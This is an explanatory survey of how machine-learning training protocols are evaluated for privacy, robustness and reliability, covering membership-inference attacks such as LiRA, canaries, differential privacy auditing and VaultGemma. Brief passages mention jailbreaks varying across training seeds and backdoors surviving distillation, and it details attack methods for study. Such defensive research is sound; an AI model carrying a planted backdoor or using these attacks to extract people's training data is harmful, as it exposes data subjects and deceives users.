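# Evaluating the Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Training Protocols: Privacy, Robustness and Reliability Together

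## What is a training protocol, and what makes one trustworthy?

In machine learning, a developer collects data, such as labelled photographs or a large body of text, and a computer adjusts a model's weights, which may number in the billions, until the model's outputs fit that data. A training protocol is the full procedure for doing this. It specifies which records to use, which optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) to run and for how long, how to divide the work among several machines, whether to fine-tune the model afterwards on a smaller dataset, and how to shrink it before release. Developers mostly judge a protocol by its utility, meaning how well its models do their task on new data. They usually measure this by accuracy on a test set kept out of training.

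Test accuracy does not measure whether a model exposes someone's medical record, whether a malicious user can fool it, or whether it still works when conditions change, all of which matter to the people who supply the data or depend on the model. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2025) groups these concerns under robustness, privacy, security and reliability, and notes that researchers commonly study them separately.

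### One model or the whole procedure

A training protocol can be written as a function A that takes a dataset D and returns a model θ, so θ = A(D). *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) uses this notation. The function is randomised because training normally starts from random weights and goes through the records in random order, and some protocols also add noise on purpose. In software, a number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two runs on the same data with different seeds give different models, so A(D) stands for a probability distribution over models, and each run draws one model from it.

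Where the protocol A ends is partly a matter of definition. If a team trains twenty models, keeps the one with the best score and then rounds its weights to save memory, the selection and rounding are also part of the protocol, because users only interact with the final model.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Even on the ordinary images, two copies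 with nearly the same accuracy disagreed on 16% of them on average.

Other properties vary even more. Certified robustness counts a model as robust on an input only when a proof shows that no small change to the input would change the model's answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% in this measure over ten seeds, with the best and worst seeds 83% apart. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that even the seed of a benign fine-tuning run affects how harmful a language model's answers are overall.

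Testing a protocol therefore requires more than testing one model. A clinic about to install a particular model needs to know about that model, but a company that will rerun the same protocol every month needs to train several models to see how much they differ. Comparing two protocols using one run of each assumes that a second run of either would produce the same score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the random seed and found that the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar people usually quote.

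Privacy is a property of the training protocol, even when the protocol is run only once. Suppose one run in a hundred produces a model that reveals a patient's record in its outputs. The other ninety-nine models would pass any inspection, but the patient would still have been exposed to the risk. Differential privacy, the standard mathematical limit on leakage, therefore compares the distribution of outputs a randomised procedure could produce from one dataset with the distribution it could produce from a neighbouring dataset. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) describes this comparison.

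The number of models an organisation discloses also matters. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) study the set of all models that score within a small tolerance of the best one. Working mainly with decision trees and linear models, they found that an organisation with many such models can switch to another when an attack succeeds against the one in use. However, an outsider can learn more about the training data from each additional model the organisation discloses.

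### From raw data to released model

Suppose five hospitals want software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They start from a public image model that a company trained on millions of everyday pictures. Each hospital selects eye images from its archive, and doctors label them. The hospitals then train the model together by federated learning. In each round, a central server sends out the current model, each hospital computes an update on its own images, and the server averages the updates into the next model. The hospitals may compress their updates before sending them to save bandwidth, which is called gradient compression. A contractor then fine-tunes the joint model on a few thousand images from the clinics that will use it. Finally, an engineer compresses the model so that it can run inside the camera.

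| Step | Who can observe | Who can tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Anyone, since it is public | Its supplier |
| Selecting and labelling images | Staff at each hospital | Anyone able to add images or change labels |
| Joint training | The server sees every update; each hospital sees every new joint model | A hospital that sends false updates; the server's operator; authors of the software libraries |
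| Fine-tuning | The contractor sees the model and the new images | The contractor; whoever supplies the images |
| Compression | The engineer sees the full model and any sample data used for tuning | The engineer; the maker of the compression tool |
| Use | Users see outputs; anyone who copies the file off the camera sees the weights | Anyone able to alter the photographs that go in |

Usynin, Ziller and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Machine Learning and the Semblance of Trust*, reject the term "privacy-preserving" for federated learning, which many publications use because the images never leave the hospital during joint training. They separate input privacy, which keeps others from seeing the data, from output privacy, which limits what others can infer from the results of a computation. Encrypting the updates helps with input privacy but doesn't limit what others can infer from the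 finished model. Encryption also makes it harder to check that each participant followed the protocol, since a check may require looking at what the participant computed. A participant can also do a lot of damage without seeing anyone else's data, by sending malformed updates or by sending none and stalling the training.

An evaluator can use a table like the one above to build a threat model, a description of what an attacker knows, can see, can change and wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to disrupt the service, corrupt the outputs or extract private information. Five of the six capabilities NIST lists are control of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use or the source code, and the ability to send queries. The sixth,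 "label limit", is a restriction on attackers, who can plant records but cannot choose their labels. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing about it and can at most query it. NIST (2026) opened a draft new edition for comment in November, which keeps this scheme and concentrates on agentic systems, in which models take actions as well as give answers.

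The claim that the retina software protects privacy has no definite meaning without a threat model. The software might protect privacy against an insurer who can only submit photographs and read the answers, but not against the server's operator, who sees every update. NIST recommends white-box tests as a check on the worst case because they assume an unrealistically strong attacker.

### Four ways to compress a model

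Compression changes the model that earlier tests examined, so the protocol includes it. Four methods are in common use, and developers often combine them.

**Quantization** stores each weight with fewer bits. In the simplest version, the engineer picks a step size s, replaces each weight w with the whole number q = round(w / s), caps q at the largest number the bits allow, and has the model compute with s × q instead of w. Four bits can hold the whole numbers from −7 to 7. Suppose a layer has weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.14 and 0.04. With s = 0.70 / 7 = 0.1, the stored numbers are 7, −3, 1 and 0, and the model computes with 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. The weights now take up an eighth of the space they would need at 32 bits. No weight has changed by more than half a step, but the smallest has been rounded to 0. Outliers make the rounding coarser. If the layer also had a weight of 7.0, the step would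 have to grow to 1.0 to cover it, so 0.70 would become 1 and the three smaller weights would all become 0.

*Post-training quantization* rounds the weights of a finished model, often after the engineer has run a small sample of data through it to choose the step sizes. *Quantization-aware training* puts the rounding inside the training loop. The model computes with rounded weights while the optimiser adjusts full-precision copies of them. A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its slope is zero there and can't guide the optimiser. Engineers usually ignore the rounding when computing slopes to get around this. Quantization-aware training tends to preserve more accuracy at very low bit counts, but it requires a training run and suitable data.

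**Pruning** removes parts of the network. Developers commonly set the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, assuming that these contribute least. Scattered zeros save storage but speed up the model only on hardware or software designed for them, so some developers remove whole neurons or filters instead. After pruning, developers usually train the network a little longer to recover accuracy, which may use the private training data again.

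**Low-rank factorization** replaces an n × m weight matrix with the product of an n × r matrix and an r × m matrix. The original has nm entries, and the two factors together have r(n + m). For n = m = 4,096 and r = 512, that is about 4.2 million entries instead of 16.8 million. The method saves space only when r is below nm / (n + m), which is 2,048 here. A smaller r also preserves less of the original matrix's detail.

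**Distillation** trains a smaller model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities, for example 70% diseased, 25% healthy and 5% unreadable, whereas ordinary training would give it only the label "diseased". Its training loss measures the gap between the two models' probabilities. The student starts with its own weights, so it can learn about the teacher's training data only through the teacher's answers, unless it also trains on that data directly. Faults can also pass to the student through those answers. *No Free Efficiency* (Liu, Sakuma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which distillation passed on or even amplified a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and later activates with a trigger.

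### Privacy, robustness and reliability

A protocol protects privacy when its models reveal general patterns and very little about any one person's record. The hospitals want their model to learn that older patients have more eye disease, but it should not reveal that a particular patient's photograph was among the training images. Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define this kind of leak with a game in which an attacker examines a model and guesses whether its training set included a particular person's data. The better the attacker can do, the more the protocol leaks. Their example of a failure is a network trained on Texas hospital records, where attackers could pick out training records using only the explanations that accompanied the model's predictions. Knowing only that someone's record was in a hospital's training data reveals that they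 were a patient.

Security researchers use "robustness" to mean the ability to keep giving correct outputs while an attacker interferes with the inputs or the training data. In the best-known failure, which NIST describes, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs, which stopped a classifier from recognising them.

Reliability concerns failures that happen without an attacker. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts a standard that defines it as doing what is required without breaking down, over a stated period and in stated conditions. In machine learning it includes calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. D'Amour and colleagues found a reliability failure in software much like the hospitals' own. They fine-tuned ten retina classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, then tested them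 on a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more across the ten models on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two models with nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras differed markedly in calibration on the new one, and a buyer could not have told from the ordinary test results which of the two to avoid.

Definitions of these terms vary. In NIST's framework, "robustness" means maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances", which covers both the new camera and the stickers. Security researchers use the word more narrowly and treat the new camera as a question of reliability.

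Official definitions of trustworthiness also go well beyond these three properties. NIST lists seven characteristics: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, including control of harmful bias. NIST is revising this framework and has released a draft successor for comment (NIST, 2026). *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a guide from the UK's National Physical Laboratory (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), adds adaptability and the measurement of uncertainty. Researchers draw up lists to suit their purpose. For example, *Decomposed Trust* (2025) examines low-rank language models for privacy, adversarial robustness, ethics and fairness.

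Some of these extra characteristics are hard to attribute to a training protocol. Accountability depends on the organisation around the model. Explainability depends on the audience, and Adel and colleagues point out that one clinician may accept an explanation that another rejects. Fairness is easier to quantify, but it has many competing definitions, and part of it is already covered by reliability, which includes whether a model works less well for some groups than for others. D'Amour and colleagues saw hints of this in ten skin-disease classifiers that differed only in random seed, some of which seemed to perform more evenly across skin types than others. The evidence is thin, since sampling noise could explain the variation for most skin types, and it looked systematic for only one (p = 0.03).

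NIST warns that addressing the characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, because there are usually trade-offs between them. Vassilev, a NIST researcher, goes further in a presentation and says they cannot all be maximised at once, giving the trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness as an example.

### Equal accuracy, different protocols

Suppose two teams each offer the hospitals a protocol. Protocol P trains a model from scratch on 60,000 eye images. Protocol Q fine-tunes a public model on 8,000 carefully chosen images and then quantizes it to four bits. Each team trains five models and reports their average results. All the numbers are invented.

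| Test | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test images | 92% | 92% |
| Training images an attacker identifies while wrongly accusing 1 in 1,000 others | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy on images an attacker has slightly altered | 41% | 22% |
| Accuracy on images from a new camera | 74% | 86% |

The protocols tie on the usual measure, and Q costs far less. A hospital that also tested the new camera would readily choose Q, while one that tested only for attacks would choose P. In the privacy row, both protocols expose 120 training images (0.2% of P's 60,000 and 1.5% of Q's 8,000), so any given image in Q's smaller training set is 7.5 times as likely to be exposed. Which protocol is better depends on whether the software will be used in a locked clinic full of new cameras or on a public website, so the hospitals need to see every row to choose between them.

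Two models can be about equally accurate but differ in privacy and robustness. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers, one on a small set of highly informative images and the other on a larger set of uninformative ones, and adjusted the set sizes until the classifiers' accuracy matched. On a face-recognition dataset, the small-set models reached 44.26% accuracy and the large-set models 44.01%. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, one of their membership attacks identified 1.51% of the training images for the small-set models and 0.32% for the large-set models. An attack that alters an image step by step also succeeded sooner against the small-set models, which still classified an average of 1.30 successive versions correctly, compared with 2.34 for the large-set models. These results are averages over only three seeds, and few people would deploy a classifier that is wrong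 more than half the time, so they are better evidence that such gaps exist than of how large they are in practice.

A joint evaluation can reveal such a gap because it applies every test to the same set of trained models, in the form the developer will release. Suppose instead that one team audits privacy on the full-precision model, another attacks the quantized version, and a third checks calibration on a model trained from a different seed. All three results may be correct, but the hospitals would still not know how any single model performs on all three tests.

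## How is the privacy of a training protocol measured?

Researchers mostly measure privacy by attacking their own models. The usual attack is membership inference, in which the attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training data. Strobel and Shokri use this attack to define a leak. Other attacks recover some of the training data itself. Extraction attacks get a language model to reproduce passages from its training text, and gradient inversion reconstructs inputs from the updates that machines share during joint training. Membership inference is easier to score because the evaluator knows which records were used in training. Attackers also use it as a step in extraction.

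*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the membership inference game precisely. A challenger draws a training set from a data source, trains a model on it and flips a coin. If the coin lands heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set; if it lands tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same source. The attacker receives the record with its correct label, can query the model and draw more data from the source, and must say how the coin landed. Random guessing is right half the time. Both kinds of record have to come from the same source, because otherwise the attacker could win by telling the sources apart without using the model.

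The simplest strategy uses the loss, a measure of the model's error. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so the attacker answers "member" whenever a record's loss is below some threshold. But records differ in difficulty. Any competent model will have a low loss on a sharp photograph of a healthy retina, even without training on it, while a blurred picture of an odd lesion may get a low loss only from a model that trained on it.

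### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, deals with this by working out what to expect for each record separately. Attacking a record x takes five steps.

1. Train many shadow models, which are models the attacker builds with the same protocol on datasets of known content. Half of them train on x and half do not. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most datasets, each trained on a random half of the data, so that the same models served for every record.
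2. Record each shadow model's confidence p in the correct label of x, and convert it to a score, log(p / (1 − p)). Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, but the converted scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on x, and another to the scores from models that did not.
4. Compute the same score for the model under attack. Divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second. The result is the likelihood ratio.
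5. Answer "member" if the ratio is above a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations and fewer detections.

Suppose the shadow models score the blurred photograph at 4 on average when they trained on it and at 1 when they did not, each with a standard deviation of 1. (Scores of 4 and 1 correspond to confidences of about 98% and 73%.) If the released model scores 3.5, the ratio is e^(−0.125) / e^(−3.125) = e^3, or about 20, which is good evidence that the model trained on the photograph. The sharp photograph might score around 5 in both groups. If the released model also scored it at 5, the ratio would be near 1 and give no evidence either way, although the loss attack would have picked the sharp photograph as the more likely member.

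According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test beats a likelihood ratio test at a given rate of false accusations. LiRA only approximates the likelihood ratio, because it reduces each model to a single number and assumes that these numbers follow bell curves. It also takes a lot of computation, although an evaluator who already has the data and the protocol can run it more easily than a real attacker could. Carlini and colleagues offer a version that needs less computation because it uses only shadow models trained without x, which the attacker can train before choosing a target. At a false-accusation rate of 0.1%, this version finds at most 20% fewer members than the full attack.

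*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still describes LiRA as widely accepted as the best membership inference attack at very low false positive rates. The paper also reports that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's loss on test data to its loss on training data. A developer can monitor that ratio without training any shadow models, but because it is an average over all records, it cannot show which people are exposed.

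### Why average accuracy misleads

Older evaluations reported how often an attacker guessed right on equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the loss attack was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most certain of membership, the guesses were right only 48% of the time. The attacker's confident guesses were reliable only for the 1% of images with the highest loss, all of which were non-members. Identifying non-members doesn't help someone prove that a particular patient was in a hospital's records.

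An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Its accuracy is 50.05%, the same as a useless attack that has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user.

They therefore report the true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of true members an attacker identifies while mislabeling only a tiny share of non-members, such as 0.1%, as members. The privacy row in the hospitals' comparison of protocols P and Q used this measure. Attacks rank differently by this measure than by accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the loss attack has 59.4% accuracy and a TPR of 0.0% at 0.1% FPR. An earlier attack by Long and colleagues, which makes confident guesses only about outliers, has 53.5% accuracy and a TPR of 2.2% at the same FPR. LiRA has 63.8%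 accuracy and a TPR of 8.4%.

With equal numbers of members and non-members, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 8.4% at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% means 84 correct accusations for every false one. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, the same attacker would make slightly more false accusations than true ones. Evaluators deliberately report TPR and FPR without assuming a proportion of members, because they seldom know what it will be among the people an attacker cares about.

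### The most exposed record

The true positive rate at a low false positive rate is still an average over records, so it can hide severe leakage about one person. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd protocol called "name and shame", which outputs only whether one chosen person's record is in the dataset. That person has no privacy, but an evaluator who averages over 50,000 records would find almost no leakage, and even less after adding more records.

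Ordinary training has a milder version of the same flaw. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the data, to compute a separate TPR for every image. At 0.1% FPR, the TPR was 4% for the whole dataset and 99.9% for the most exposed image. The most exposed images were mislabelled (such as people labelled "truck"), ambiguous, or unusual (such as a boat on land).

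Training 20,000 models for each evaluation is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues use canaries, which are records that the evaluator plants in the training data to measure their effect. They make 500 canaries that imitate the most exposed natural record and include each one in a random half of 64 training runs. They then attack the models with LiRA, or with an attack better suited to the defence, and report the TPR on the canaries alone. For ordinary training, images with random wrong labels closely match the exposure of the most exposed natural image. The 500 most exposed natural images would be a poor substitute for canaries because their TPR as a group is only 63%.

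They applied this to five methods that are supposed to hide membership without any mathematical guarantee.

| Defence | Idea behind it | Canaries that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Discourage overconfidence in training, then replace the model's confidences with random ones in the same order | Mislabelled images |
| RelaxLoss | Stop the training loss from falling below a set level | Mislabelled images |
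| SELENA | Train several teachers on parts of the data; for each record, the student learns only from teachers that never saw it | Mislabelled images with a near-duplicate in the data |
| Data-free distillation | Train the student only on synthetic images | Mislabelled images |
| Self-supervised learning | Learn features from unlabelled images, then fit a simple classifier | Images from a different dataset |

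Measured leakage was between 2 and more than 50 times as high as in the same test on randomly chosen images. The ranking of the methods also changed. Data-free distillation was second worst of the five, with a true positive rate of 72.2% on its canaries, although it had seemed to be one of the most private methods because the student never sees a real image.

The measured leakage depended on the attack as well as the canaries. HAMP scrambles the confidences that LiRA depends on, so plain LiRA had a TPR of only 2.1% on ordinary images. Aerni and colleagues then tried a cruder attack, which used only whether the model correctly classified 18 shifted and flipped copies of an image, and found almost three times as much leakage. SELENA's designers had proved that the answer to a query about one record leaks nothing about that record's membership. The proof did not cover leakage through similar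 records, and the TPR was 52.7% for mislabelled images with a duplicate.

All these experiments used CIFAR-10, and the canaries only imitate a worst case. The exact figures would not apply to retina photographs, but an evaluation on such photographs that omits the most exposed records could be wrong by a similar factor.

### Differential privacy

An attack can find a leak but cannot show that there is none. For that, a developer needs a protocol that comes with a proof. A protocol A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible outcomes,

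P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For example, S could be all the models that would lead an insurer to conclude that a certain patient was in the data. If ε and δ are both zero, that conclusion is equally likely whether or not the patient took part, and the protocol has learned nothing from anyone. One person's record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1, and at most about 3,000 times as likely when ε = 8. The small number δ allows for rare outcomes that break this limit. Developers set δ far below one divided by the number of records, because a protocol that published one record at random would satisfy the definition with δ at about that level.

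The guarantee also holds after any later processing that does not use the private data, such as rounding the finished weights to four bits. Retraining a pruned network on the private images can weaken the guarantee, so that step needs its own protection.

The standard way to train with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. Each step of training goes as follows.

1. Put each record into the current batch independently, with a small probability q.
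2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch. The gradient shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss on that record.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length is more than a limit c, shrink it to length c.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise with standard deviation σc to every coordinate.
5. Update the weights with the noisy total.

If c = 1 and a record's gradient has length 10, clipping cuts that record's influence to a tenth. Clipping limits how far any one record can push the model, and the noise hides a push of that size. Each step still leaks a little, so the developer has to add up the leakage over the whole run. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) gives a rough formula for one common measure of the total, ℓq²/σ², where ℓ is the number of steps. Under this formula, doubling the number of steps doubles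 the leakage, and doubling the noise cuts it to a quarter.

### What an attack can prove

Membership inference and differential privacy fit together neatly. Take one record x, and let S be the set of models about which an attacker would say "this one trained on x". When the protocol does train on x, the chance that its model falls in S is the attacker's TPR. When it trains on the same data without x, the chance is the FPR. Putting these into the definition gives

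TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, and so ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

An attacker who achieves 5% TPR at 0.1% FPR has a TPR-to-FPR ratio of 50. If we ignore δ, ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9. If the developer had claimed ε = 2, the proof or the code would be wrong, because at ε = 2 no attacker can exceed a TPR of e² × 0.1%, or about 0.74%, at that FPR. A careful auditor allows for sampling error in both rates before computing the bound. The rates must also describe what happens to x over the protocol's randomness. An auditor who instead measures the share of a population that an attacker picks out from one model needs a further argument to bound ε.

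The result is only a lower bound because someone may devise a better attack. If a new attack found 20% of members at the same FPR, the bound would rise to 5.3 without any change in the protocol. A proof gives only an upper bound because it covers every possible attacker, including one who sees each noisy update and knows every other record, and real attackers usually see and know much less.

The privacy that a proof guarantees can be far weaker than the privacy measured by attacks. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy until its proven ε exceeded 100 million, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. Yet attacks on every other defence with similar accuracy had a true positive rate on the canaries at least 5.5 times as high. DP-SGD may protect people far better than its proof shows, or attackers may not yet have found the right method. The experiment cannot distinguish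 between these explanations.

Proofs also apply to the algorithm on paper, and the code may differ from it. If a programmer clips the gradient of the whole batch instead of each record's gradient, or adds too little noise, the guarantee is lost with no visible sign. An audit can catch the error when its lower bound on the privacy loss is above the claimed upper bound.

### Auditing with fewer training runs

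The direct way to audit privacy is to train the model hundreds or thousands of times, with and without one record, and count how often the attacker correctly guesses whether the record was included. The runs are independent, so the statistics are simple, but few organisations would retrain a large model even ten times for an audit.

Steinke and colleagues reduced the number of training runs an audit needs to one. The auditor flips a separate coin for each of many canaries, adds those whose coin lands heads to the training data, and trains the model. The auditor then guesses "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest. If the protocol satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), which is 73% for ε = 1. An auditor who got 90 out of 100 guesses right could conclude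 with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.6.

One-run auditing requires the auditor to control the coin flips, and it tends to give loose bounds. Auditing an image classifier with a proven ε of 4, Steinke and colleagues could show only that ε was at least 1.8. They had white-box access, which *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes as seeing the weights and gradients throughout training and being able to inject gradients. In a comparable setting, *UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) reports a bound of about 1.3 for a black-box auditor, who can only add records and examine the final model. Shadow models also don't fit an audit limited to one run, so *Detectability without Interference* (2026), a study of canary design, ranks canaries by their loss instead of using LiRA. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats the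 coin flips as a message sent through a noisy channel and uses this to work out when a single run can support an audit.

Liu and Xiong attribute much of the looseness to canaries that affect one another. If two canaries look alike and only one is in the training data, the model also does better on the other, which makes them harder for the auditor to tell apart. With real images as canaries, their estimates of ε fell as the number of canaries grew. Mislabelled canaries interfere less but reduce the model's accuracy. Their remedy, UniAud, trains the model on random inputs paired with random labels, which contain no pattern to generalise from. The auditor compares the model's loss on each canary's actual label with its loss on a fresh random one, so every canary serves as its own control. In their experiments, this matched the best black-box audits that use thousands of runs. Because the model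 trains only on artificial data, the method checks whether the privacy code works but cannot measure any particular patient's exposure. A second version, UniAud++, adds canaries as a side task during normal training, with a slight loss of accuracy.

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* describes how to audit a finished model without access to its training. The auditor uses some records that were certainly in the training data and some that certainly were not. The records were not assigned to these groups at random, so the groups may differ in other ways. To correct for this, the auditor trains a separate classifier to estimate each record's propensity score, which is the probability, based on its content alone, that it was in the training data. A correct guess about a record with a propensity of 0.99 is weak evidence that the model leaks information. One version of the method keeps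 such a guess only about 1% of the time, but always keeps a correct guess about a record with a propensity of 0.5.

For a small GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the correction lowered the bound at the last audited checkpoint from 1.86 to between 0.67 and 0.76. These values are in μ, a measure related to ε for which zero also means no leakage. The method fails if the groups barely overlap. With Enron emails as members and a collection of spam as non-members, the classifiers could tell the groups apart almost perfectly, and the corrected bound fell to zero. The corrected bound is also invalid if the classifier understates the difference between the groups. Nobody can confirm that the classifier's estimate is good enough, although a critic can refute it by building a better classifier.

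| Training runs | What the auditor does | What the auditor has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds or thousands | Trains with and without one record | The chosen record is close to the worst case |
| One | Flips a coin for each canary, then trains once | The coin flips are independent, and the canaries interfere too little to hide a leak |
| None | Compares known members with known non-members | The groups overlap, and the estimates do not understate how they differ |

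### Membership tests on language models

Outsiders who test a large language model are usually limited to zero-run audits, and many have ignored differences between the members and non-members they compare. They choose both groups after the model's release, for instance by taking older books as members and books published after the training cut-off as non-members. The later books mention newer people and events, so an attacker can separate the groups by date and appear to have detected memorization.

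*SoK* (2024), a review of this literature, tested six such datasets with a classifier that only counts the words in each text and never queries the language model. All six showed strong differences between members and non-members, so high attack scores on these datasets are poor evidence of leakage. Any evaluator can run the same check in advance.

Membership inference on language models becomes difficult when the text inside and outside the training data is alike. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations. First, developers train on enormous datasets and often use each text only once, which may leave little trace of it. Second, text outside the training data shares many phrases with text inside it, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Because of this overlap, a failed attack on one document doesn't show that a person's details are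 safe. The model may have learned them from other documents, even if that one was never in the data. The paper suggests extending the game to leaks that people care about, such as those of personal identifiers or a user's data as a whole.

Near-duplicates can make a model look safer than it is. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* gives the example of a wildlife dataset with consecutive frames of the same animal. A random split can put one frame in the training data and the next among the non-members. A model that has memorised the first frame will respond similarly to the second, which makes the member hard to tell from the non-member. The hospitals would have the same problem if they split their archive by photograph instead of by patient.

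Randomly planted canaries avoid both errors, but only the developer can plant them. Fully open models offer another way to avoid these errors. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on OLMo 2, a language model whose training data is public. They matched members and non-members on three characteristics and removed any supposed non-member they found in the training corpus. They also made a deliberately mismatched version to test how differences between the groups affect attack results. They report that their findings also hold for models outside the OLMo family, for which an evaluator could not do the same filtering.

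### What a guarantee costs

VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD and released openly, illustrates the trade-off involved in a formal privacy guarantee. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) still presented it as proof that differential privacy works at production scale.

*VaultGemma* (Google's VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words. A document could enter the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats the copies as separate records. The standard group-privacy bound multiplies ε by the number of copies, so seven copies give ε = 14 and a larger δ, which is almost no protection. Someone whose details appear on hundreds of web pages has even less. The team also tested the model for memorization by giving it the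 first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model they tested showed some memorization.

DP-SGD needs very large batches to keep the noise small relative to the combined gradients. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, with batches averaging about 518,000 sequences. It processed about 53 trillion tokens in total, about four times the size of the dataset. Google Research's accompanying blog post, *VaultGemma*, adds that the noise makes training less stable.

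VaultGemma is also weaker than Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size. It scores 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B. On a set of easy science questions, it scores 51.8, compared with 71.3. The team considers VaultGemma comparable in usefulness to non-private models from about five years earlier, such as GPT-2.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had the models write encyclopedia articles and checked the facts. For science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B. Neither comparison isolates the effect of privacy, because Gemma 3 has a newer training recipe and Gemma 2 2B, although trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma, has twice as many parameters.

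A smaller experiment suggests that differentially private training loses facts that appear rarely in the data. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts that appeared at different frequencies. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts. These thresholds come from a tiny dataset and would be lower with batches the size of VaultGemma's. The difficulty would remain, however, because DP-SGD limits a rare record's influence in the same way whether it contains a patient's diagnosis or the capital of a small country.

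Perplexity, the usual measure of utility, can miss this drawback. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model at ε = 16, it often predicted the text of an article better than the non-private version, but got fewer facts right in the articles it wrote.

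## How are robustness and reliability measured?

Evaluators measure robustness much as they measure privacy, by attacking their own models. The usual attack alters an input at the time of use. An adversarial example is an input x′ that lies close to a normal input x but gets a wrong answer from the model. To make "close" precise, the evaluator chooses a way of measuring distance and a limit ε, and allows any x′ within ε of x. (This ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy.)

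Two distances are common for measuring changes to images. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 levels, which is hard to see. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Results under the two limits are not comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. Many proofs of robustness cover L2 distances of only 36/255, or about 0.14.

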